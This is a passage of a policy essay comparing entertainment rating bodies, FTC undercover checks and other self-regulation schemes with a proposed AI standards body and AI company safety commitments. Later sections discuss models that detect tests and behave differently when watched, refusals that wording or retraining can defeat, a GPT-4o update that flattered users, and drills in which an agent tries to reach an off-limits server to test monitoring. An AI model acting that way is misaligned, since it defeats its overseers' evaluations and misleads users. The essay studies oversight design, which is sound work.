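Much of this failure came from the rule's limited scope rather than from violations. The coalition required the notice only for games that developers submitted for rating after February 2022. A developer could leave it off a popular 2017 game without breaking the rule, even if the game still earned a lot of money from loot boxes. Xiao drew his sample from earlier lists of top-earning games, so it probably contained a larger share of old games than the store as a whole. He also concluded that buyers could generally rely on the ESRB and PEGI notices for newly released games. But the exemption matters as much to a parent as a violation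 would, because children often play games that came out years ago.

Xiao cites an earlier study, of a different rule, that makes voluntary compliance look worse. Apple requires games in its store to disclose the odds of winning each item in a loot box. Among the 100 highest-earning iPhone games in the UK, only 64% of those with loot boxes did so. In mainland China, where the law requires disclosure, the rate was 95.6%. The share of games that did not disclose their odds was about eight times as high under Apple's rule. The two markets differ in other ways, so the law may not account for the whole gap. Apple could remove games that broke the rule, but evidently did not do so often.

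The rating bodies' response to Xiao was mixed. The ESRB and IARC kept their policies on older games, and PEGI admitted that it had not solved enforcement on mobile phones, where there are far more games to check. Some national bodies went further. Germany's rating body began labelling new games with loot boxes in January 2023. Since September 2024, Australia's official classification scheme has given new games with paid loot boxes at least an M rating, which in Australia means "not recommended for children under 15".

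### Whether income from a risk slows a body down

The ESRB began rating violent games within about six months of promising a system in 1994. It responded more slowly to loot boxes. Public anger about them peaked in late 2017, and in 2018 the ESRB introduced a vague notice that covered every kind of in-game purchase. It added a specific notice for loot boxes in April 2020. When Xiao wrote, loot boxes did not affect a game's age rating from the ESRB or PEGI, so a game rated suitable for everyone could contain them, whereas realistic violence would have raised its age category. Both bodies also avoided the term "loot boxes" on the label, saying it might confuse parents.

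All this fits the idea that a body moves slowly when its members earn money from the risk. A warning about blood may even help sell a game to adults, but one about random purchases could put off the parents who keep paying for them. The evidence is far from conclusive, though. Reviewing thousands of old games is a lot of work, whoever profits from them, and PEGI relabelled many old titles even though it also has its roots in the games industry. It may have done so because European governments were threatening the industry more seriously, and Belgium was already applying its gambling law to loot boxes. If so, income from a risk slows a body down mainly when no government is pressing it to act.

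An AI standards body would face this problem with only some risks. Hardly any paying customer wants help with a biological weapon, so developers lose little by agreeing to refuse it and letting someone check. But security firms and programmers pay for skill at finding flaws in software, and customers also pay for agents that can work for hours without asking permission. A body that developers fund would probably act on biology first and take longer over hacking and autonomous agents, which are closer to the dangers that made the companies want such a body in 2026.

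### Scores for the promises of 2023

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced the first large set of AI promises in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Nine more companies signed later. The companies promised, among other things, to have outsiders try to break their models before release, protect the models from theft and report publicly on what the models can do.

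*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. The three companies now planning SAFA scored highest, with OpenAI at 83%, Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple, which signed only in July 2024, 13%.

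Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would have done in its advertising anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing information with the government. Protection against theft was the weakest area, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 23%, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower one. Companies could most easily show they had kept the promises that also helped them sell their products, much as game shops found it easiest to obey a rule that cost them little.

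These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. The researchers gave a zero whenever they could not find public documents, even though the companies had promised to publish only some of this information. A company might have excellent security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves. Scores can also be too high, because a company can describe a practice that it doesn't follow. The FTC's shoppers found a similar gap in 2003, when 62% of the cinemas they visited displayed information about ratings or enforcement but only 48% asked the teenager's age.

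Judging the promises was also difficult. Two researchers scored each company separately and disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 scores before they discussed them. It is easier to agree on whether a shop sold a teenager the game. Much of the difficulty came from vague commitments, such as "advancing privacy". Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments and a public report from each company, perhaps six months after signing. In 2023 the White House had not set up any way to monitor compliance.

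### The promises made in Seoul

The promises made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more specific. The signatories agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), they were to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Publication is easy to check, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no published framework by November 2025.

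*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 existing frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores are very low, but the criteria were demanding for such a young field. A fairer comparison is with what the companies had already shown to be possible. A framework combining the best practices from the 12 would have scored 54%.

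A high score would not prove that a company kept its promises, since the researchers graded what the documents committed it to do. Any later check would also be hard, because most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, an inspector can hardly show that it broke the promise. It was also often unclear who would decide, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

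Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led to such an argument. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), 63 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by opening the model to the public in March 2025 without a safety report. A month later Google published a short document that, according to the letter, had no real detail about outside tests. Google had called the model "experimental", but the parliamentarians argued that a model anyone on the internet can use has been deployed. The letter came from a campaign group and gives only one side. The dispute lasted for months partly because the two sides could not agree on what "deployed" meant. Hassabis proposed the standards body less than a year after the letter, and SAFA's planners have not defined the word either.

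### The White House accord of September 2026

News reports use two names for the commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, call the text the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". These are almost certainly the same document, since both appeared after the same meeting on 29 September and have the same six signatories and matching contents.

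Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the accord's four parts: controls on the models, an internal team to monitor them, independent audits and oversight by the board. According to Duball, officials announced no means of enforcement, and President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start".

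The accord had no dates until December, when The Jerusalem Post reported deadlines of 31 December for hiring an auditor and 31 January for minimum internal standards. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the promises of 2023. On 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and a company that can't will have missed the first deadline.

Checking whether the auditor does any good will be much harder. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, give it little access and still have met the deadline. The "minimum internal standards" appear to be each company's own, so two companies could both comply while following very different rules. The published terms also do not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. If the findings stayed private, the public would know that six audits took place but not whether any company had failed one.

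Internal teams need authority as well as a deadline. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff raised about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. The accord calls for oversight staff with enough power to act. An auditor could check whether they have it by asking for every warning the team sent in the past year and what management did about each.

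The FTC's role is uncertain. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. However, Stan reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the dates. He is well placed to suggest that the government test the companies' promises the way his agency once tested shops.

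### An undercover shopper for AI

The closest equivalent would be a tester who opens an ordinary paid account and asks the model to do something that its developer says it will refuse. For instance, the tester could set up a server that looks like a hospital's and ask the model to break in. The developer would not know which account belonged to a tester, so it could not give that account special treatment. Each year, the tester would use the same method and publish each company's failure rate.

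This would take less work per attempt than the FTC's checks. The agency had to send a teenager to a particular shop each time, and often made only 15 to 80 attempts per chain. A tester with software can send hundreds of requests in an afternoon. Suppose one developer's safeguards fail in 5% of cases and another's in 10%. About 430 independent requests to each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The requests would have to differ in substance, since 430 versions of one question would be closer to a single test.

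Testers of AI models would face some difficulties that the FTC never had. A teenager who bought a game did no harm, but a tester who gets a model to answer a dangerous question about a pathogen has obtained dangerous instructions. The tests would need harmless substitute questions that the same safeguards should block. A model might also recognise the fake hospital as a test. And developers' terms of use often forbid such testing. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that unclear company policies discourage outside investigators, who worry about legal action. Members of a standards body could fix this fairly easily by agreeing in advance not to close testers' accounts or sue them.

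An auditor posing as a customer learns nothing about the models a developer uses internally, and much of the accord concerns those models. To check them, the auditor would need the board's permission to run unannounced drills. The auditor could instruct an AI agent to try to reach an off-limits dummy server, then record whether the monitoring system raised an alarm, how long it took and whether anyone stopped the agent. Only a few people at the company should know the date.

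Some promises still call for an ordinary audit, because a tester posing as a customer can't find out whether a board committee met in January or whether the company finished its tests before a launch. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders examine whether developers follow their own frameworks, and notes that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to commission such reviews. Reviewers can examine internal records that customers never see. But the company usually knows when the reviewers are coming and may choose them itself, so the reviews would work best alongside the surprise tests.

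Several organisations could run the undercover checks. The Commerce Department's testing center and Britain's AI Security Institute have people who know how to test models, but both depend on good relations with developers for early access to those models. A non-profit like SaferAI has more freedom but less money. SAFA could pay for the work, but its founders should not choose the tests or see the results before publication, because they would otherwise be judging themselves. The FTC would need technical help, but it has done undercover checks before and does not need early access.

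Publishing the results might be enough to improve safeguards that are cheap to fix, as it was for Mature games. If a developer failed 10% of the tests while its rivals failed 2%, its business customers would complain and it would probably repair the filter within weeks. Withdrawing a model from the market because of a test result would cost much more, and the FTC's surveys offer no evidence that publicity could persuade a company to do that.

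## Hidden content and products that change after release

American shops once pulled a best-selling game off their shelves within weeks, after its rating turned out to be wrong. The ESRB's raters had correctly judged what the publisher showed them, but the disc also held a scene that they had never seen and that ordinary players could not reach. Reviewers of AI models will have this problem more often and in a worse form, because a model's developer may not know what is in it, and because users and developers keep changing models after release.

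### The locked scene in San Andreas

Rockstar Games made *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* for its parent company, Take-Two Interactive. During development, Rockstar's staff built part of an interactive sex scene and then cut it from the game. They left the code on the disc in a form players could not reach, along with unused images of nude female characters. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc., and Rockstar Games, Inc* (2006), gives the dates.

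The companies submitted the PlayStation 2 version to the ESRB in mid-September 2004 without mentioning the scene or the images. On 23 September the ESRB rated the game Mature, with descriptors that already included "Strong Sexual Content", and the companies began selling it in October. In January 2005 they asked the ESRB to reissue the same rating for the PC and Xbox versions, which it did about three days later.

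The PC version came out in June. Two days later an outside programmer posted a program called "Hot Coffee", which unlocked the scene. An updated version on 11 June used the nude images to undress the female characters. Rockstar at first blamed hackers, but within weeks console players were reaching the same scene with extra hardware, software and codes. The scene had been on discs in people's homes for about eight months. On 20 July the ESRB revoked the Mature rating, and the companies agreed not to contest a change to Adults Only.

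That change raised the recommended age only from 17 to 18, but many national retailers pulled the game. According to the FTC, Take-Two put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million. The companies released a patch that disabled Hot Coffee, agreed to relabel or recall all remaining stock, and later published a second edition, rated Mature, without the scene.

In June 2006 the companies settled with the FTC. The agency considered it deceptive that they had used the phrase "content rated by ESRB" in advertisements for discs that held content the ESRB had not rated. It did not accuse them of breaking an ESRB rule. The settlement required them to disclose on packaging and in advertisements any content relevant to a rating, unless they had already disclosed it properly to the rating body. They also had to set up a system for reviewing everything in a game before submitting it.

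The Los Angeles Times' *Take-Two Says FTC Approves Settlement* (2006) reported that the companies paid no fine for San Andreas but could be fined up to $11,000 for each future violation. The Washington Times (2006) reported that members of Congress criticised the FTC for taking nearly a year to do so little. Their complaint about the speed was reasonable, but shops had already punished Take-Two heavily by returning the game. The company would have had to commit more than 2,200 violations at the maximum penalty to lose as much as it did on those returns.

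### Stricter disclosure and the Oblivion case

Under the ESRB's published 2004 requirements, publishers had to disclose content that players could unlock with cheat codes or find as hidden extras. The requirements did not mention content that players could reach only by altering the game's code, so Take-Two and Rockstar had a reasonable defence. In July 2005, the ESRB closed this gap by requiring publishers to disclose or remove any relevant content on the disc, even content they never meant anyone to see.

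The next case involved *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a fantasy role-playing game that Bethesda Softworks and a Take-Two label released in March 2006 with a Teen rating. In May the ESRB raised the rating to Mature for two reasons. Someone had modified the PC version to show topless female characters, using an art file on the disc. The raters also found more detailed blood and gore in the game than they had considered the first time. Bethesda maintained that its submission had been accurate but accepted the new rating.

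Shops that refused to sell Adults Only games did sell Mature ones, so Oblivion stayed on sale and Bethesda suffered much less than Take-Two. The size of the penalty depended on which rating threshold the game crossed, not on how much the publisher had concealed. The gore is the more useful part of the case for thinking about AI, because the first review underestimated it even though it was in the ordinary game, with nothing to unlock.

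The ESRB had been able to impose fines and corrective measures since 2000, and in 2006 it raised the maximum fine for failing to disclose relevant content to $1 million. Corrections can cost a publisher more than the fine. The San Andreas returns had cost Take-Two more than 24 times the new maximum. Vance (2024), the ESRB's president, writes in *ESRB's Secret Weapon* that a publisher with the wrong rating on its packaging may have to reprint or put a sticker on every box still in warehouses and shops. She adds that most publishers submit their packaging and advertising for approval beforehand to avoid such mistakes.

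The stricter rules seem to have worked, since no hidden-content scandal of the same size has followed. Conditions in the games industry helped. A publisher can search its own disc for leftover scenes because its staff made them. If it misses one, the ESRB knows whom to hold responsible, shops can return the unsold copies, and the publisher will need another rating for its next game.

The recall covered only unsold copies, and the patch worked only if a player installed it, so a teenager who wanted to see the scene could keep the old disc. The ESRB could accept this because a few thousand more people seeing a crude sex scene was not a disaster.

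### One rating for one version

A CARA rating covers only the version its raters watched, so Motion Picture Association rules let CARA keep a copy of that version and compare it with what cinemas are showing. Before the public has seen the rated version, the producer can give back the certificate and have a new cut rated instead. After release, the original version keeps its rating and a new cut needs its own. If the two ratings differ, the distributor must withdraw the first version from every American cinema before showing the second, so that nobody buys a ticket for one and sees the other.

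If a producer has not accepted a rating within six months, CARA's chair may also require the raters to watch the film again before certifying it.

Game companies could hardly work under rules like these, because they change their products constantly. Activision released *Crash Team Racing Nitro-Fueled* in June 2019 and began selling in-game currency for it about six weeks later, after critics had published their reviews. A publisher that adds content to a rated game generally needs a new rating only if the addition is stronger than the existing rating allows, and the publisher is the first to judge whether it is. The ESRB has used a warning notice for content created by other players since 1997. In 2025 Fortnite, where players build and share their own games, began using the international coalition's questionnaire to rate those games.

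A notice is sensible when a parent can read it and decide whether to let a child play online. But an AI body that approved a model "as supplied" and disclaimed responsibility for what users did to it would leave much of the danger unassessed.

### What an AI developer can't disclose

If the ESRB had asked Rockstar about undisclosed content on the disc, someone at the company could have answered. An AI developer can't give a complete list of a model's abilities, because they emerged from training. A duty to disclose would still produce useful information, such as the results of the company's own tests, warnings from its staff and any known ways around the safeguards.

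It should also cover what the model could do before the developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests. That training usually leaves much of the underlying ability in place, so a refusal is a bit like the lock on the San Andreas scene. Someone who finds the right wording may get past it, and someone with a downloaded copy may be able to train the refusals away. Since 2005, the ESRB's rule has been to ask about everything on the disc, including content players aren't supposed to reach. An AI body could likewise test a version of the model without refusals as well as the finished product. The first test would show how much harm the model could do if its safeguards failed, and the second would show how hard they are to defeat.

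A disclosure rule on its own can also give a company a reason not to look for dangers, if the company is responsible only for those it knows about. The FTC's settlement addressed this by requiring Take-Two and Rockstar to examine their games thoroughly and report what they found. An AI body would similarly need to specify which tests a developer must run before claiming to have found nothing.

Tests are also less reliable when the model can recognise them. A game behaves the same way for a rater as for a customer, but an AI model may not. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a UK AI Security Institute report, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models often conclude on poor grounds that the people they could harm are simulated. They recommended counting bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model has reached that conclusion.

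A model that detects signs of a test can mislead a reviewer in either direction. It may behave better than usual because the reviewer is probably watching, or worse because no real person is likely to get hurt. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and turned the pollution controls up. Researchers discovered this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. The equivalent for AI is to keep monitoring how a model behaves in real use after it has passed review, which no rating body needed to do with a film.

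### The same model with better tools

A user can make a model more dangerous without changing the model. Suppose that breaking into a network takes ten steps, and that a model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the break-in in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Then a user adds a tool that detects a failed step and lets the model retry it once. If the retry also has an 80% chance of success, each step succeeds 96% of the time, and the break-in succeeds in about 66% of attempts (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66).

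If the body had set its limit at 25%, the model would have passed and then gone far over the limit, even though its developer hadn't hidden or changed anything. Reviewers can reduce this risk by giving the model the best tools available during the test, but they can't use tools that don't exist yet. Further training has a similar effect. A customer may train a general model on its own specialised material, and the resulting model may be able to do things the reviewers never thought to test.

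Developers also change the models they host on their own servers. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it so eager to please that it praised users' bad ideas. The company's tests before the launch had looked good, but users complained, and it began to withdraw the update within four days. A developer that controls the servers can undo a mistake for all users almost at once.

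If a body took 30 days to review every such update and a developer changed its model every two weeks, each new version would arrive before the reviewers had finished with the last. The body could instead run a short set of automatic tests on minor updates and save the full review for larger changes, such as letting the model run programs or act for hours without supervision.

The body would also have to decide which earlier version each update should be compared with. Suppose it requires a full review whenever a model's score on a hacking test rises by five points or more, and a developer makes four updates that each add four points. If the developer compares each update with the one before, the score will rise by 16 points without a review, but comparing with the last fully reviewed version would trigger a review at the second update. That comparison requires access to the approved version,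 which is why CARA's practice of keeping a copy of the rated film is useful here.

### Approval that expires

A permanent approval makes sense for a film, which will be no more violent in ten years than it is today. An approved AI model can become more dangerous even if its developer doesn't change it, because other people keep improving the tools used with it. An approval could therefore lapse after, say, six months unless the developer renewed it.

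Hassabis wants new tests perhaps every quarter, but he does not say that approvals would expire or that a changed model would need retesting. Under his plan as written, a model that passed in January could stay on sale even if it would fail the April tests.

An expiry date would also require the developer to produce evidence that its model was still safe. To cancel a permanent approval, the body would have to gather evidence against a model that was earning its developer a lot of money, and then defend its decision in a dispute. But expiry could disrupt customers who build their own products on these models. A hospital should not lose its records software overnight because two organisations disagree about a test. A notice period would help, and the body could restrict the riskiest uses first.

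The body would also need to hear about problems between reviews. The ESRB found out about Hot Coffee because a programmer posted it publicly and players talked about it. But someone who discovers that an AI model can help with a serious crime may keep it quiet. Developers of hosted models can check their usage records for signs of such misuse, so the body should require them to report serious incidents, as some state laws already do. One developer's report could prompt checks on similar models from competitors.

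### Releases that nobody can undo

Expiry dates and incident reports are much less useful once a developer has published a model's weights. An open-weight model on someone else's computer sends no records back to the developer, and nobody can switch it off when its approval lapses. The developer can publish a safer version, but an attacker will keep the old one. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) accepts that developers lose control at this point and argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. Thinking Machines, which publishes such models itself, also states in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that "release is irreversible".

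*Guardrails for growth*, a report published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists weak safeguards for irreversible release among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. It calls for stronger safeguards, evidence of safety before release, mandatory incident reports and a power to halt deployment. Incident reports and the power to halt deployment would help most with hosted models, while the safety of open-weight models would depend almost entirely on the evidence required before release.

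To illustrate how much stricter the proof might need to be, suppose that releasing a model brings 6 units of benefit but, if the model is dangerous, causes 10 units of harm for each month attackers can use it. The release is worthwhile only if the benefit is larger than the chance that the model is dangerous multiplied by the total harm.

| Kind of release | Months of extra harm | Total harm if dangerous | Highest acceptable chance of danger |
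|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, withdrawn after two months | 2 | 20 | 30% |
| Open weights, useful to attackers for two years | 24 | 240 | 2.5% |
| Open weights, with an equally dangerous open model due in six months anyway | 6 | 60 | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. In the first two rows, the acceptable risk falls by a factor of 12 because the harm lasts 12 times as long. Open release also lets researchers inspect the model and lets a company run it without sending private data to anyone. If these added benefits doubled the total benefit, the limit in the second row would rise to 5%, which is still much stricter than the limit for a hosted model.

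The third row is the one developers will want to use, and it relies on the same argument about careless rivals as the clauses in the companies' safety frameworks. Every open-weight developer can make that argument about the others, so a body should ask for evidence about a particular rival model before accepting the argument.

Stricter proof would require at least that skilled testers spend several weeks trying to make the model dangerous, including by retraining it, since users will be free to do the same. Developers can also take reversible steps first. Thinking Machines recommends staged releases, along with help for defenders and research into whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence. For example, a developer could offer a model through its own servers for a few months, study how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if it found no serious misuse.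 This would not show what people could do by retraining the model, so it could not replace the testers' work.

Stricter rules for American developers could also backfire. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and argues that the United States will cede the field to China unless it makes safer ones a national priority. If a standards body held up American open-weight models for months, some businesses would choose a Chinese model that nobody had checked. The objection is strong for those businesses but weaker for attackers, who don't care which model is safest by default and would welcome another powerful one to modify.

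## What legal backing changes

A private standards body can ask for strong evidence before an open-weight release, but a developer that never joined can ignore the request unless a law makes it binding. Britain and Germany gave legal force to film and game ratings from bodies that the industries had already set up. Their experience is a fair guide to what AI companies would gain or lose if a government did the same with SAFA's decisions.

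### Britain: from trade board to statutory censor

A 1909 law let local councils in Britain license cinemas, and the councils used the licences to control films. Film companies wanted one national decision instead of hundreds, so in 1912 they founded the British Board of Film Censors, now the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC). The board still has no legal power over cinemas, because the councils kept that power. Councils nearly always follow the board's ratings but can set stricter or looser ones. Westminster kept David Cronenberg's *Crash* out of its cinemas although the board had passed it for adults. In 2002 several councils let younger children see *Spider-Man*, which the board had restricted to those aged 12 and over. The board soon changed that rating to admit younger children with an adult.

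For video, by contrast, Parliament made it a crime to supply most titles without a certificate. It did so in the Video Recordings Act 1984, after a newspaper campaign against violent "video nasties". The government chose the BBFC to issue the certificates. The board could now keep a video off the market by refusing it a certificate, so for video the label system was also a seal system.

The horror game *Manhunt 2*, which was rated Adults Only in America in 2007, shows how the British system worked. The BBFC refused it a certificate twice. The publisher appealed to the independent Video Appeals Committee and won four to three. The High Court then ruled that the committee had used the wrong test of harm, but the committee reconsidered and reached the same result, and the BBFC issued an adult certificate in March 2008. The publisher got a hearing from people who were neither part of the BBFC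 nor the publisher's competitors, which an American studio appealing to CARA does not get. But the dispute took about nine months, and after a delay that long, probably nobody would still want an AI developer's model.

Most games were exempt from the 1984 Act. Since July 2012, it has been illegal for British shops to sell a boxed game rated 12, 16 or 18 under PEGI, the European system, to a child below that age. The Games Rating Authority, which applies PEGI's criteria in Britain, can also refuse a certificate, as it did in 2018 for *Omega Labyrinth Z* because of the game's sexual treatment of characters who looked like children. The law covers discs and cartridges but not downloads, so it has applied to a smaller share of sales as the market has moved online.

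### Germany: the state in the room

Germany's film industry set up its rating body, the FSK, in 1949, and the games industry set up the USK in 1994. Game ratings were advisory until April 2003, when a new youth protection law made them binding. Legally, the ratings are decisions of the state governments, which rely on the industry bodies to assess the films and games.

USK testers play a boxed game through and present it to a panel of four youth protection experts, who can't work in the games industry. A permanent representative of the states sits with the panel and can accept its recommendation or appeal against it, whereas at CARA nobody can appeal on the public's behalf.

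The law also gives publishers a reason to submit their games for rating. A federal agency can put harmful media on an official list, after which shops may not advertise or openly display them, but it can't list a game that already has a rating. An AI law could copy this, for example by protecting approved models from some emergency orders, though that would be dangerous if an approval turned out to be wrong.

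| System | Who judges | Who can overrule | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| British cinema | BBFC staff | The local council | Prosecution, or loss of the cinema's licence |
| British video | BBFC staff | Video Appeals Committee and the courts | Up to two years in prison for supplying an unrated video |
| British boxed games | Games Rating Authority staff | An appeals panel and the courts | Up to six months in prison for selling to a child below the rated age |
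| German films and games | Panels run by the industry bodies, with a state representative | Appeal panels, or a state government within its own territory | Fines of up to €50,000 |

### Did the law make the ratings work better?

Neither country seems to have published anything as systematic as the FTC's undercover surveys, so nobody can say how much compliance rose when the ratings became binding.

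In August 2009 the British government discovered that its predecessors had never notified the European Commission of the 1984 Act, as European law required, which made the Act unenforceable. Parliament did not fix this until January 2010. In the meantime, trade associations told their members to carry on as before, and mainstream distributors largely did. This suggests that habit and reputation can sustain a rating system for a while, but everyone knew the law was coming back, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen after a permanent repeal.

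German researchers criticized both the accuracy and the effect of the USK's ratings. The Criminological Research Institute of Lower Saxony reviewed about 60 violent games in 2007 and judged many of the ratings too mild, which the USK disputed. The institute's 2005 survey found that around half of ten-year-old boys had played games rated 16 or 18. Binding ratings can stop shops from selling such games to children, but children can still borrow them from older brothers.

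Loot boxes provide better evidence, since far more games disclosed the odds under Chinese law than under Apple's rule. But American shops mostly stopped selling Mature-rated games to teenagers, though no law required it. Legal backing probably matters most when compliance is expensive, and holding back a finished AI model is very expensive.

### Why American courts rejected borrowed ratings

American legislatures tried the simpler method of writing the film association's ratings into law without taking any control over the raters. In *MPAA v. Specter* (1970), a federal court blocked a Pennsylvania law that banned showing trailers for unsuitable films before family features and used the association's ratings to decide what was suitable. Another court that year struck down an ordinance in Kenosha, Wisconsin, that kept minors out of films the association had rated for adults. Piepenburg explains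 that courts have rejected such laws because the ratings are not based on recognisable standards. She reports one exception, a school district's rule against showing R-rated films to pupils, which a court considered a reasonable educational policy.

Minnesota had the same problem with a 2006 law that would have imposed a $25 fine on anyone under 17 who bought or rented a video game rated Mature. A federal judge blocked the law, partly because it handed a public decision to the ESRB, a private body whose ratings the public had no way to challenge. An appeals court upheld the block in 2008, but mainly because the state had not proved that the games caused harm.

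These rulings combine an objection about speech with objections about vague standards and private power, and they apply to AI with different force.

The speech objection looks weakest against a test of whether a model can hack. Courts have treated computer code as speech while letting the government regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. A law that blocked a model because it could break into hospital networks would also concern what the model does. Blocking a model for giving misleading political answers would be much closer to film censorship, and a law that did so would probably fail. Open-weight developers have a better speech argument than others because they publish something that researchers read and study, but *Corley* also involved publication.

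Whether the objection to vague standards applies depends on how the test is written. "No more than 5% of these break-ins may succeed" is far more definite than CARA's estimate of what parents would think. But if the tasks and the passing score are secret, a developer can't know in advance what the law requires. The Council on Foreign Relations essay suggests a partial answer, which is to publish the overall rating, give detailed findings only to the developer, and classify the most dangerous details. A court could then review the secret part in private, as courts already do in some national security cases.

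The most serious objection to SAFA concerns private power. Congress can let a private body help regulate an industry only if a public agency supervises it, and courts have become stricter about this. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), an appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before its federal supervisor had reviewed the decision. A law that banned the sale of any model without SAFA's approval, with no agency supervising SAFA, would therefore be vulnerable to legal challenge even if SAFA's tests were excellent.

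### Chemical plants and air pollution

Firms inside and outside a voluntary scheme are easier to compare in the chemical industry than in entertainment. The industry's American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow safety and environmental codes, but in the early years the association did not require outside checks or expel members that fell short.

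King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 American chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They measured performance by the toxic releases that plants must report to the government, adjusted for plant size and line of business. Members of the industry's self-regulation programme improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that firms with poor records could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little, because they faced no sanctions for doing so.

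A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), also found that members polluted more, by about 16% when weighted for toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same researchers, found that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. An explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas much of the damage from pollution falls on the neighbours. If that explains the difference, a voluntary AI body may be quite good at preventing failures that hurt developers, such as model theft, and much worse at preventing attacks on other people's networks.

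Legal pressure can affect whether companies keep voluntary promises. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the government they would police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they were only trying to satisfy the official making the threat. Facilities with bad records were the least likely to reform.

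So a government that wants SAFA to work should probably inspect frontier developers often, including those with good reputations, and not just threaten them into signing an agreement. The finding is a correlation among factories, and the research did not test whether it holds with only a handful of firms. But it gives some reason to doubt the White House accord, because the signatories made their promises under political pressure and the accord had no inspection programme.

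### What FINRA has that SAFA would lack

Hassabis's proposal and SAFA both borrow from FINRA, the private regulator of brokers, which depends partly on law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises FINRA.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly every firm that sells securities to the public | Voluntary, with the rules unsettled |
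| New rules | The SEC generally has to approve them after public comment | No outside approval |
| Access | Can demand records and testimony | Whatever members agree to give |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | None announced |
| Appeals | An internal council, then the SEC, then a federal court | None announced |

Compulsory membership is the most important of these. A broker that resigns from FINRA over a fine has to stop selling to the public, so FINRA can impose large fines (it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million in 2021), and firms usually pay them. A developer that resigned from SAFA over a fine could go on selling the same products.

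A regulator with legal powers may not use them. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) collects complaints that FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labelled none, although a consultancy thought at least 13 deserved the label. The consultancy advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it has an interest in finding problems, but zero is still surprisingly low.

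FINRA is also an odd model for release decisions. It licenses people and firms and examines their conduct, but it does not test each share or bond before anyone may buy it.

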